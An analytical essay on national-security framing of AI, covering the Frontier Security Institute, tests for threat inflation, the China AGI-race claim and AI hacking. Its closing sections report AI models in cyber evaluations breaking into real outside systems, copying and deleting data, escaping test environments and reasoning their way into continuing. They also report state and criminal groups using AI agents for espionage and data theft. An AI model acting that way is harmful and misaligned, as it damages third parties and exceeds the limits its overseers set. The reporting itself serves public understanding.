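The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, kept its own name but announced a new Washington organisation, the Frontier Security Institute, in June 2026 (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). The institute is meant to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Unlike the British and American government bodies, it is clearly a security-oriented centre, judging by its mission.

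Frontier Security Institute's *Research* sets out four programmes:

- combining findings from AI companies that cannot legally share them with one another
- testing advanced models for military uses, with the company Scale AI
- studying how AI affects deterrence between nuclear powers
- teaching federal policymakers about AI, with George Mason University

The institute had no publications when it set out these plans, so they are evidence only of what it intended to study. They also cover different kinds of work. The deterrence programme is security research by any definition, while a course for officials might just teach them how language models work.

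Most of the Frontier Security Institute's first leaders came from security posts. The executive director, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the Navy, then advised the defence secretary on China and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Aaron Frank, the research director, had worked at RAND and, according to the institute's *The Team*, led projects for the intelligence community. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, had worked on security as a deputy head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and had also been acting commerce secretary. The fourth leader, Susan Malandrino, came from communications and had advised the president of the international Red Cross federation.

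With the possible exception of Frank, none of the four is an AI governance researcher who changed subject, so they are almost a textbook case of entry. The parent organisation, the Center for AI Safety, kept its own work broad. *Research Projects* still describes technical and conceptual research on large-scale risks to society, and *CAIS Newsroom* includes a dashboard on wages lost to AI and campaigns with musicians and film-makers.

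The parent's outlook also shows some sign of change. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the announcement that "Frontier AI is now a national security technology". A coder should record that as his framing of AI and not use it to classify the subject of the nonprofit's papers, such as those on the wellbeing of AI systems.

The launch of the Frontier Security Institute looks different in a dataset depending on whether the analyst counts the institute and the Center for AI Safety as one organisation or two. The institute's *Frequently asked questions* describes an independently governed affiliate with its own editorial standards, but the center funds it. Suppose the center has 40 staff, none working on national security, and the institute has ten, all of whom do. Counting them together would show one nonprofit that moved a fifth of its staff into security, while counting them separately would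 show an unchanged nonprofit and a new security-oriented centre. Separate counts are closer to what happened to the people involved, but a combined count better reflects how the nonprofit chose to spend its money.

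## Telling a security frame from a genuine threat assessment

Even a clear move toward security in publications, citations, grants and career histories wouldn't show why it happened. Critics would blame a fashionable frame that was easy to fund, and researchers would reply that AI had become more dangerous. Security language should become more common in either case.

An analyst has to distinguish a security frame from a threat assessment, which is a judgement about the capability or intent behind a danger, or about its likelihood. A threat assessment states its evidence, and others could prove it wrong. Classical securitization theory is little help in making this distinction because it sets aside whether a threat is real.

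### Floyd's theory of just securitization

Rita Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), argues that security scholars can't leave that question out. Some threats exist whether or not anyone talks about them, and only a real threat can justify breaking normal rules. Her summary in *Symposium introduction* gives five conditions for starting a securitization:

- An objective existential threat endangers the survival or essential character of something.
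- That thing deserves protection. A state qualifies only if it meets people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
- Those who securitize the issue sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
- Exceptional measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Meeting all five conditions makes securitization permissible, but usually not obligatory. Floyd accepts that the conditions are so strict that perhaps no real case has ever met them all.

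In the same symposium, the criminologist Ian Loader compares studies of securitization with studies of moral panics. Scholars in both fields usually imply that people overreacted but seldom show it. Critics who use "securitized" as a reproach against AI governance researchers likewise still have to show that those researchers overreacted.

Floyd doesn't require certainty to call a threat "objective". She judges people by the evidence they had, and excuses those who relied on good evidence but turned out to be wrong. If the threat comes from an adversary, she looks for both capability and hostile intent, and compares what the adversary says with what it does. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that this method underestimates the security dilemma. Frightened states and aggressive ones both build weapons, and outsiders can't easily measure what either could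 do with them. A government that builds an enormous data centre may want military superiority, fear falling behind or hope for economic growth. Rataj suggests also asking which opportunities to do harm the other side has passed up.

Some threats involve no hostile intent. Floyd has separate categories for dangers that people cause unintentionally, such as climate change, and for natural ones, such as tsunamis. A developer's loss of control over an AI system would belong in the first category, and the lack of an identifiable enemy would be no reason to dismiss it.

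Floyd's theory covers only exceptional measures. Fiona de Londras, a law professor, points out that much of the international response to terrorism after 2001 took the form of permanent laws and institutions, which are hard to judge using the theory. Floyd accepts this. The same limit applies to AI, since export controls and testing agreements are mostly ordinary policy. Floyd's first condition is the most useful for research publications, because an analyst can ask whether the evidence supported a claimed threat even when nobody proposed an emergency measure.

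### What scholars mean by threat inflation

Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009) defines threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern about a threat than disinterested analysis would justify. Several contributors find this definition imperfect. One difficulty in applying it to AI governance is that disinterested analysts are hard to find, since almost everyone who knows the subject well has an employer, a funder or a past prediction to protect.

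Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers more specific signs:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case assumptions on many questions that have little to do with one another
- lower standards of evidence for alarming reports than for reassuring ones
- circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from its weapons

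Kaufmann finds all four in the American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003, and concludes that officials chose their policy first and then selected intelligence to support it. A Carnegie Endowment commentary from February 2004 argues instead that intelligence services, legislatures, most of the press and think tanks all failed together, and describes this as less comforting than lying would have been. So even after the war had exposed the error, informed observers disagreed about how much of it was deliberate. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, also disagreed about why public debate had failed to correct it.

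In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) explains why such disputes are hard to settle. She reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for appeals to fear by people who sincerely believe the danger is massive. Both can produce the same speech. Private documents sometimes help tell them apart, but Donald Rumsfeld's memo telling his staff to "keep elevating the threat" could have come from a cynic or a believer. For researchers, the equivalent documents would be emails, early drafts and unsuccessful grant applications, which outsiders rarely see.

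Nearly all of these examples involve governments. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, for instance, attributes American threat inflation to the country's power, which lets its leaders pursue ambitious foreign policies that they have to sell. Researchers don't have that motive, though they may exaggerate to attract funding or attention. Kaufmann's signs are still useful for judging their work because an analyst can look for them in published texts.

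### How much a finding is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. Here the two explanations are "framing", where authors use security language because it is fashionable or useful, and "honest assessment", where they use it because the evidence persuaded them.

> likelihood ratio = chance of the finding under framing ÷ chance of the finding under honest assessment
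>
> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The percentages in this table are invented, and the odds start out even.

| Finding | Chance under framing | Chance under honest assessment | Ratio | New odds of framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security language becomes more common | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| An author keeps a claim after its refutation | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| An author drops a claim after its refutation | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 1 to 2 |

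The rise in security language doesn't help distinguish framing from honest threat assessment, because it was equally likely under both. Counting it more accurately wouldn't change that. Keeping a refuted claim is evidence of framing, because an honest assessor would do it much less often. Someone who began with even odds would end at 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of framing. Someone who began by thinking framing unlikely, at 1 to 4, would end at 3 to 4, or about 43%, and could reasonably still favour honest assessment.

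How the analyst found the example also matters. Suppose a critic checks ten authors and reports only that one of them kept a refuted claim. If all ten were honest assessors acting independently, the chance of finding at least one who kept it would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If all ten were framing, it would be nearly 100%. The ratio is about 1.1, so the example is almost no evidence of framing. If the critic also reports that the other nine dropped the claim, the ratio for the whole group is 3 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.006, which is strong evidence of honest assessment.

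The real percentages would be hard to estimate because we seldom know for certain why an author adopted a frame. Still, the calculation gives a way to choose tests. A good test measures something that honest assessors and people following a fashion would do at very different rates.

### Specific claims and secret evidence

Someone who has assessed a threat should be able to say who the attacker is, what they could do and how likely an attack is. "Our enemies will use AI to destroy us" includes none of these details. A genuine assessment would be closer to "Criminal gangs could use current models to shut down small hospitals, and we put the chance of a serious case this year at 30%", because it covers all three and later events could provide evidence against it.

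In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell asked the United Nations whether the world should take the risk that Saddam Hussein might someday use weapons of mass destruction. He named an actor and a capability but gave no likelihood in the passage Kaufmann quotes. Four months earlier, an American intelligence estimate had judged that an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons was unlikely.

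The Iraq case also shows how this test can mislead. Officials made many specific claims about weapons, and the claims were wrong. Detail makes a claim easier to check, but it can also make a false claim more convincing until someone checks it. The test is also unfair to people who study accidents, because accidents have no attacker.

Secret evidence is harder to judge. Readers often can't tell whether a vague claim comes from a researcher with a security clearance who had to leave out the best support, or from one who has no support and is hinting at secrets. Kaufmann reports that the Bush administration publicized favourable intelligence and suppressed the rest, so partial disclosure can be worse than none. An appeal to classified evidence should count for little unless people who have access to it and no stake in the conclusion have confirmed it.

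### Claims that outlive their evidence

The author in the likelihood-ratio example kept a claim after it was refuted. An author can also change a claim without new evidence. In 1999 Kenneth Pollack, an influential analyst of Iraq, co-wrote an article arguing that there was no better alternative to containing Hussein. By 2002 he was arguing that Hussein was too reckless to deter. Kaufmann observes that Pollack based this view mainly on seven decisions Hussein had made between 1974 and 1993. All seven predated the 1999 article by years, so they can't explain why Pollack changed his mind, though other evidence might.

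Applying this test to AI requires identifying exactly what a study refuted. An experiment showing that a 2023 model gave little help with biological weapons would refute a claim about that model. It would be much weaker evidence about models released three years later, so a researcher could still worry about those without ignoring evidence. A researcher may also have several independent reasons for a belief, only one of which the study refuted.

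People can also keep making a claim out of pride or for political reasons. Rosenberg describes how politicians who have raised an alarm lose credibility if they later play it down, so they continue to raise it. A researcher in that position might have made an honest assessment at first and only later turned it into a frame. Conversely, a skilled advocate might concede a minor error to look trustworthy.

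### Agreement among people with different interests

If a defence contractor's analyst, a civil liberties group and an academic with no outside funding all reach the same estimate, funders' preferences probably don't explain the agreement. Agreement among three grantees of one foundation is weaker evidence, because the foundation may have chosen them for their views.

However, people with different funders can still rely on the same source. According to Kaufmann, at least ten members of Congress cited Pollack when explaining their support for the war, and Pollack persuaded moderates and liberals who distrusted the administration. A count of endorsements would have shown broad agreement, much of it based on one book. The analyst has to trace each judgement to its original evidence and count the sources instead of the people.

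Disagreement about a threat is also hard to interpret. Rosenberg quotes scholars who say that many people gain from inflating threats while nobody has an equally strong incentive to deflate them. That may be true of terrorism, but AI companies that want to avoid regulation have a good reason to play down some dangers. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), for example, cybersecurity experts dispute the gloomiest accounts of AI hacking. A reader would want to know what both these experts and the pessimists have at stake.

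### Remedies that fit the danger

A researcher who is mainly worried about a danger should recommend something that would reduce it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) examines how comparisons with nuclear weapons affect AI policy. One result of the comparison is the recommendation to Congress, mentioned earlier, for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to advanced AI. Such a programme might help if the danger were a rival's military lead. But it would do little about criminals who misuse publicly available models, and could make those criminals more capable if the new models were released or stolen.

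Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful in one respect, because it highlights the danger of letting one person make enormously consequential decisions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while the harm from an AI model may come later, when many people misuse it. An author who borrows a remedy from nuclear policy therefore needs to explain how it would work for a product with millions of users.

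A poor remedy doesn't prove that the author exaggerated the danger. People who understand a technology may know little about policy, and some recommend a weak measure because they think it is the only one that could pass. A remedy can also fit the danger well because someone chose the danger to justify it. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason for war because everyone could agree on it. Removing Hussein would have removed the alleged danger, but by Kaufmann's account officials had chosen that remedy first. It helps to check what an author recommended before the threat became prominent, since someone who has proposed the same policy for three different dangers may care more about the policy than the dangers.

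### Old warnings and prevented harms

Warnings about computer security are old enough to check. Brito and Watkins (2012), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, compared cyber doomsday scenarios with the portrayal of Iraq before 2003 and with the "bomber gap", a supposed Soviet lead in bombers that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s, and noted the interests of a military-industrial complex. CITP Blog's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* replied that their conclusions were wrong. An analyst could settle part of this dispute by listing every dated, specific warning from that period and checking what happened. Picking a few memorable failures or successes would repeat the critic's mistake with the ten authors.

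Scoring a warning requires knowing how likely the researcher thought the event was. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 10% a year should still expect a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five years without one. For a sceptic who puts it at 1% a year, that chance is 95%. Five years without an attack therefore favour the sceptic, but only by a ratio of about 1.6.

A warning may also look false because it prevented the harm. For example, researchers might warn hospitals about a flaw that AI tools could exploit, and no attack follows because the hospitals repair it. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim that their warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs its own evidence. An analyst could check whether attackers hit hospitals that ignored the warning, or whether the repaired systems recorded failed attempts. For a danger that would affect the whole world at once, there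 may be no unprotected group to compare.

### Treating comparable dangers alike

Readers can check for Kaufmann's sign about double standards by swapping the names. If an author calls a Chinese model's hacking ability a threat to civilization, would the author say the same about an American model with equal ability and equally weak safeguards? The 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 drew an objection of this kind. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic said that other deployed models already had the capability that caused concern, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

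Unequal treatment can be justified. On Floyd's account, an adversary's threat depends on intent as well as capability, so a researcher may reasonably worry more about the government with the worse record. The researcher should then give evidence about intent instead of relying on the country's name. A specialist who publishes only on Chinese AI hasn't necessarily judged American AI harmless, so it is better to compare the standards of evidence they apply to alarming and reassuring news about China.

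These tests overlap, so an analyst shouldn't simply multiply their ratios. For instance, an author who never states a likelihood can't revise it when the evidence changes, and so would fail two tests for one reason.

### When a prediction helps to fulfil itself

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Anton Leicht argued that forecasts of national security agencies soon taking charge of AI could come true partly because people made them. He uses "securitisation" for any move of AI decisions from civilian and commercial circles into the national security world, which is broader than the Copenhagen School's meaning.

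He argued that the evidence for such a move was thin at the time. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The Chinese Communist Party seemed no more involved with AI laboratories than with several other industries. Yet prominent essays and company leaders treated securitization as certain.

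Leicht thinks forecasts that security agencies will take over gain influence in stages. They start with influential people, some of whom stand to gain. Established AI companies could use government ties to keep out competitors, defence suppliers could win contracts, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who oppose regulating a commercial product. Other organisations then rewrite their own proposals in security terms to avoid being left behind. Money and policy drafts follow, and people ask only how to securitize, no longer whether they should. Leicht admits that he might be "just wrong" and that AI might matter more to national security, and sooner, than he believed.

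By 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and other parts of the government had become more involved with advanced models. This could mean that the forecasters were right or, as Leicht can argue, that their prophecy fulfilled itself. Both explanations predicted more government involvement, so these events barely help us decide between them.

A predicted rivalry between states could fulfil itself in the same way, although this goes a step beyond Leicht's main argument. He warns that government involvement could turn a commercial competition into a military one, and Rosenberg adds that threatening rhetoric can contribute to a security dilemma by influencing how each side interprets the other's actions. Suppose American researchers warn that China will militarize AI, Washington starts a military programme in response, and Beijing, alarmed, starts its own. The warning has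 come true, and anyone scoring old predictions would credit the researchers. Dates would help to correct this, because the warnings couldn't have caused a Chinese programme that began before them. If Chinese planning documents from after the warnings cited the American programme as their reason, the self-fulfilling explanation would be much stronger.

Secrecy makes that evidence harder to get. Leicht points out that once AI becomes a security matter, officials can dismiss outside experts for not knowing the real capabilities. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that in 2026, treating access to advanced models as a security question left most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. A false forecast could therefore lead to the secrecy and restricted access that protect it from criticism.

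### When "cybersecurity" replaces an argument

A security label can also do damage when the danger is real and nobody has exaggerated it. In October 2026, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, a Lawfare article, argued that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. They were writing about Congress, where several bills gave different answers to the question of who should control advanced AI:

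- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt advanced models.
- Senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill would put that power in private hands.
- The FRONTIER Act would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors.

The choice between these bills depends on who has the expertise, who might abuse the power to halt a model, and who could appeal. Agreeing that AI models create serious cybersecurity risks is therefore no reason to prefer one of the bills. A legislator who says "this is a cybersecurity issue, so Homeland Security should handle it" has skipped these questions.

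Fidler had described the wider pattern in a law review article, *Cybersecurity Mission Creep*, in which policymakers recast subjects such as misinformation, antitrust rules and children's use of social media as cybersecurity problems. These subjects had seemed important but not existential, and the new label let policymakers use the politics and law of emergencies to address them. An AI model that finds flaws in software is much more closely connected to cybersecurity than antitrust is, so the label is often accurate for AI, and the objection is to what people leave out after using it.

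An analyst can test for this by replacing the word "security" with the specific harm. "Models can find flaws in hospital software faster than hospitals can repair them" might support a rule about warning hospitals early, but it doesn't by itself support giving one department power over every advanced model. If a paper no longer makes a case for its remedy without the label, its argument depended on the label. The bills are evidence about legislators, but the same test would work on think-tank reports.

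### A strategic frame around a correct assessment

Defenders of security framing rightly reply that authors can choose a frame because it will persuade and still be right about the danger. A researcher who fears that developers will lose control of advanced AI might write a memo about Chinese spies stealing models because the congressional staff she wants to reach care about China. An email revealing her motive would show that she chose the frame strategically, but someone would still have to test the developers' security to find out whether it was weak.

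An analyst should therefore report the motive and the accuracy of the claim separately:

| | The claim is accurate | The claim is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| The author chose the frame to persuade | Strategic but correct | Threat inflation, if the author knew |
| The author chose the frame from conviction | Sound threat assessment | Honest error |

Critics of securitization often show that funding influenced researchers' use of a security frame, then conclude that the danger isn't real. Their opponents make the reverse mistake when they treat evidence of a real danger as proof that funding had no influence.

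Rosenberg gives an American example of a strategic frame around a reasonable claim. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination supplied material for communist propaganda and made friendly countries doubt America's commitment to democracy. Civil rights advocates had used the same argument to link their cause to the Cold War, and it helped persuade two administrations, though many of the advocates' reasons for opposing segregation had nothing to do with the Soviet Union.

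But one scholar Rosenberg cites argues that the Cold War frame, while helping defeat legal segregation, shut out aims such as economic equality, which opponents could portray as close to communism. The researcher with the memo about spies runs a similar risk, because Congress might pay for better locks and background checks at American AI companies but do nothing about the possibility that those companies lose control of their own systems.

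## Applying the tests to the China race and to AI-enabled hacking

People have used two claims to argue for exceptional measures. The first is that China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The second is that the most advanced AI models create a serious danger of hacking. A coder might give both claims the same label because both describe a danger and are used this way, but the evidence for the second is much better.

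### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report and put this first among their ten most important recommendations. Under the proposal, the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their equipment national priority. Axios (2025) described the commission's annual report as a roadmap for Congress.

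The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's full report covers AI in a chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), where most of the evidence shows the United States ahead. Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the world's cloud computing market, compared with about 8% for the three largest Chinese providers. Alibaba's chairman said Chinese companies were at least two years behind their American peers in AI, although some analysts thought two Chinese models were roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.

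The chapter also shows that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 plan set that goal for 2030, and by one estimate the state had steered more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. But a government can want to lead in AI without trying to build AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critique published the same day as the commission's report, found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's almost 800 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and he did not reply when Obsolete asked him for comment.

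The commission's definition of AGI makes the claim hard to check. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, but also requires that they surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an average office worker would meet the first standard but not the second, so people could disagree about whether anyone had won the race.

The commissioners received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence that readers couldn't see. That would need independent confirmation.

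The recommendation for a crash programme also includes no plan for using the resulting lead. In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the writer Gwern asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. Other countries would know by then that AGI was possible and would start their own programmes. A crash programme makes more sense if its advocates can explain how they would use the lead.

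### Beijing's plans, computers and money

The fullest case against the claim comes from a preprint that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors released in May 2026, and from the Transformer article that drew on it. One of the co-authors wrote the article and another edits Transformer, so the preprint and the article should count as a single source. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been warning about race rhetoric since 2017, well before most of this evidence appeared.

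China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI applications through industry, mainly to help the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and adds that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad usefulness more than superhuman power.

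Public plans can't rule out a secret programme, since the original Manhattan Project was secret. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a national strategy would leave out AGI if Beijing had no AGI programme, and a 50% chance if it had one. The omission would then favour "no programme" by 1.9 to 1, which is useful evidence but far from decisive.

Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power, and describes centralization as necessary for any serious state-led attempt at the kind of AGI Silicon Valley has in mind. This is better evidence than the wording of a plan because computing power is harder to hide. A government that wanted to build AGI in secret would still need the chips and electricity.

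Company spending also suggests that China isn't racing. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but Alibaba is a better match for Microsoft. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Spread evenly, Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent.

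Low spending is stronger evidence of what China is doing than of what it wants, because Chinese companies may be unable to race rather than unwilling. They have less capital than their American rivals, and export controls limit the chips they can buy. Chan cites these constraints, along with Beijing's own priorities, to explain why Chinese developers concentrate on cheaper models, wide adoption and robots. If the constraints matter most, China might join the race once it has enough chips.

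Steve Hsu's report is more persuasive because it went against his usual argument. Gwern describes him as a long-time China hawk who had repeatedly predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's. After meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024, Hsu reported no Chinese Manhattan Project for AI and no interest in an arms race. But this is one visitor's impression, as summarized by Gwern, and it predates the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

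### What Chhabra and Mahmood told Congress

In December 2025, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the case to a Senate subcommittee for a race with China (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He described three competitions: to build the most powerful systems, to spread each country's technology abroad, and to use AI in the economy and the armed forces. He used the term "powerful AI" rather than "AGI".

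His best evidence of Chinese aims is Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech to the Politburo. Xi admitted to shortages in "basic theory and key core technologies" and told the party to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". The speech shows that Xi wants China to catch up, but he could have said the same things if he mainly wanted domestic chips and better factory robots.

Chhabra also described China as well behind in AI chips, an essential resource. He testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them. China had the advantage in electricity, adding more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Anthropic has an interest in this debate because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. It has also given up some revenue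 by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

Mahmood (2026) testified to the House in April 2026 for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. In his testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, he called China a "fast-following adversary" about seven months behind the best American models. He cited American intelligence agencies' judgement that the Chinese Communist Party hopes to dominate AI by 2030.

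Some of his evidence of theft is strong. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Several American developers have also accused Chinese companies of violating their terms of service by training models on the outputs of American ones.

Other parts of the testimony depend on inference. Mahmood argues that Chinese models trail American ones by such a regular interval that copying is the likely explanation. But learning from published American research could also produce a regular lag, and Chan told the same hearing that copying doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. Mahmood also describes a lone researcher who secretly corrupted a Chinese model, and concludes that Chinese intelligence could do far worse to American models and will succeed unless stopped. This comes close to the worst-case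 reasoning that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation. Chinese intelligence may well be able to corrupt American models, but that isn't evidence that it has.

Mahmood and Transformer are closer on the central question than their conclusions suggest. Mahmood says Beijing could forcibly centralize Chinese AI in the next few years, and he points to subsidized electricity and vouchers for computing power as early steps. But he also describes China's researchers and computers as scattered among many organisations. He cites an estimate that these organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

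The claim that China has an AGI project also predates all of this evidence. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2026, Mahmood still described such a project as a future possibility.

### Several competitions under one name

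Much of the disagreement goes away once the different competitions are listed separately.

| Competition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Chinese government's pursuit of AGI | No documented programme. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore" paths to it |
| Chinese companies' pursuit of AGI | Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want it, but invest far less than American companies |
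| Self-sufficiency in chips | A national effort that Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like". Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025 |
| Military AI | The commission, Chan, Chhabra and Mahmood all report that China is pursuing it |
| Adoption at home and abroad | Both countries pursue it. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |

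Most people on either side of the debate accept that the last three competitions exist. Chan, for instance, denies that AGI is Beijing's goal but supports export controls that keep American technology out of China's military. China's military AI is good evidence of military competition, so an author who cites it as proof of a race to AGI hasn't supported that claim.

These competitions have also become mixed up over time. According to an article by Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review, American concern in 2021 and 2022 was mostly about the misuse of advanced AI in general, but then became a fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Triolo is also one of the experts the commission cited on China's shortage of computing power. He and the commissioners agreed about the shortage but drew opposite conclusions from it.

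Chan's testimony gives some support to the idea that warnings of a race could help cause one. China had been building a chip industry for decades, but he thinks two rounds of American controls, under Presidents Trump and Biden, pushed the effort "into high gear". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the same possibility for AGI: even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

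### When Anthropic's models entered real systems

Chhabra's testimony also contains good evidence for the claim about hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its own model had done 80–90% of the tactical work. The campaign is evidence of hostile intent and capability, but not of a race to AGI, since the attackers were using an American model.

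The next year, Anthropic's models got into real systems without any attacker. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July, and Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment that September. All four happened in tests of hacking ability that the same outside contractor had built. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They were also running without their usual safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

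| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognized that they were real |
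| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it failed to abort the task |

Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done, worked with other AI agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents are therefore strong evidence of what these models can do to real systems, but weak evidence of how often they would do it unprompted.

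The number of incidents can't be turned into a useful rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because many of those records had nothing to do with hacking or the open internet. A useful rate would count only the tests in which a model could have reached a real target.

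Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also regretted making such strong claims about what they believed. When it recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An honest assessor would revise a claim like this after looking more closely, even if the new version was more embarrassing.

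The company has conflicting interests, because the incidents damage its reputation but also help justify the coordinated slowdown in AI development that it supports. Outsiders can check some of its work because it published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate all four cases.

Two other organisations reported related problems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the contractor's mistake can't explain that case. Anthropic's four incidents involved the same developer and contractor,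 so these outside reports add more evidence than another such incident would.

### Spies and extortionists

A model that attacks the wrong target in a test is a different danger from a criminal who uses one deliberately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers deliberate misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, including these cases:

- A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
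- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.

These cases include named attackers and actual losses, which most warnings lack. But Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. It is also hard to know how much harm AI added. Groups like ShinyHunters stole data before they had AI, and Anthropic is only estimating when it says these campaigns would, until recently, have required many skilled operators. Comparing the same group's attacks before and after it adopted AI would be a better test.

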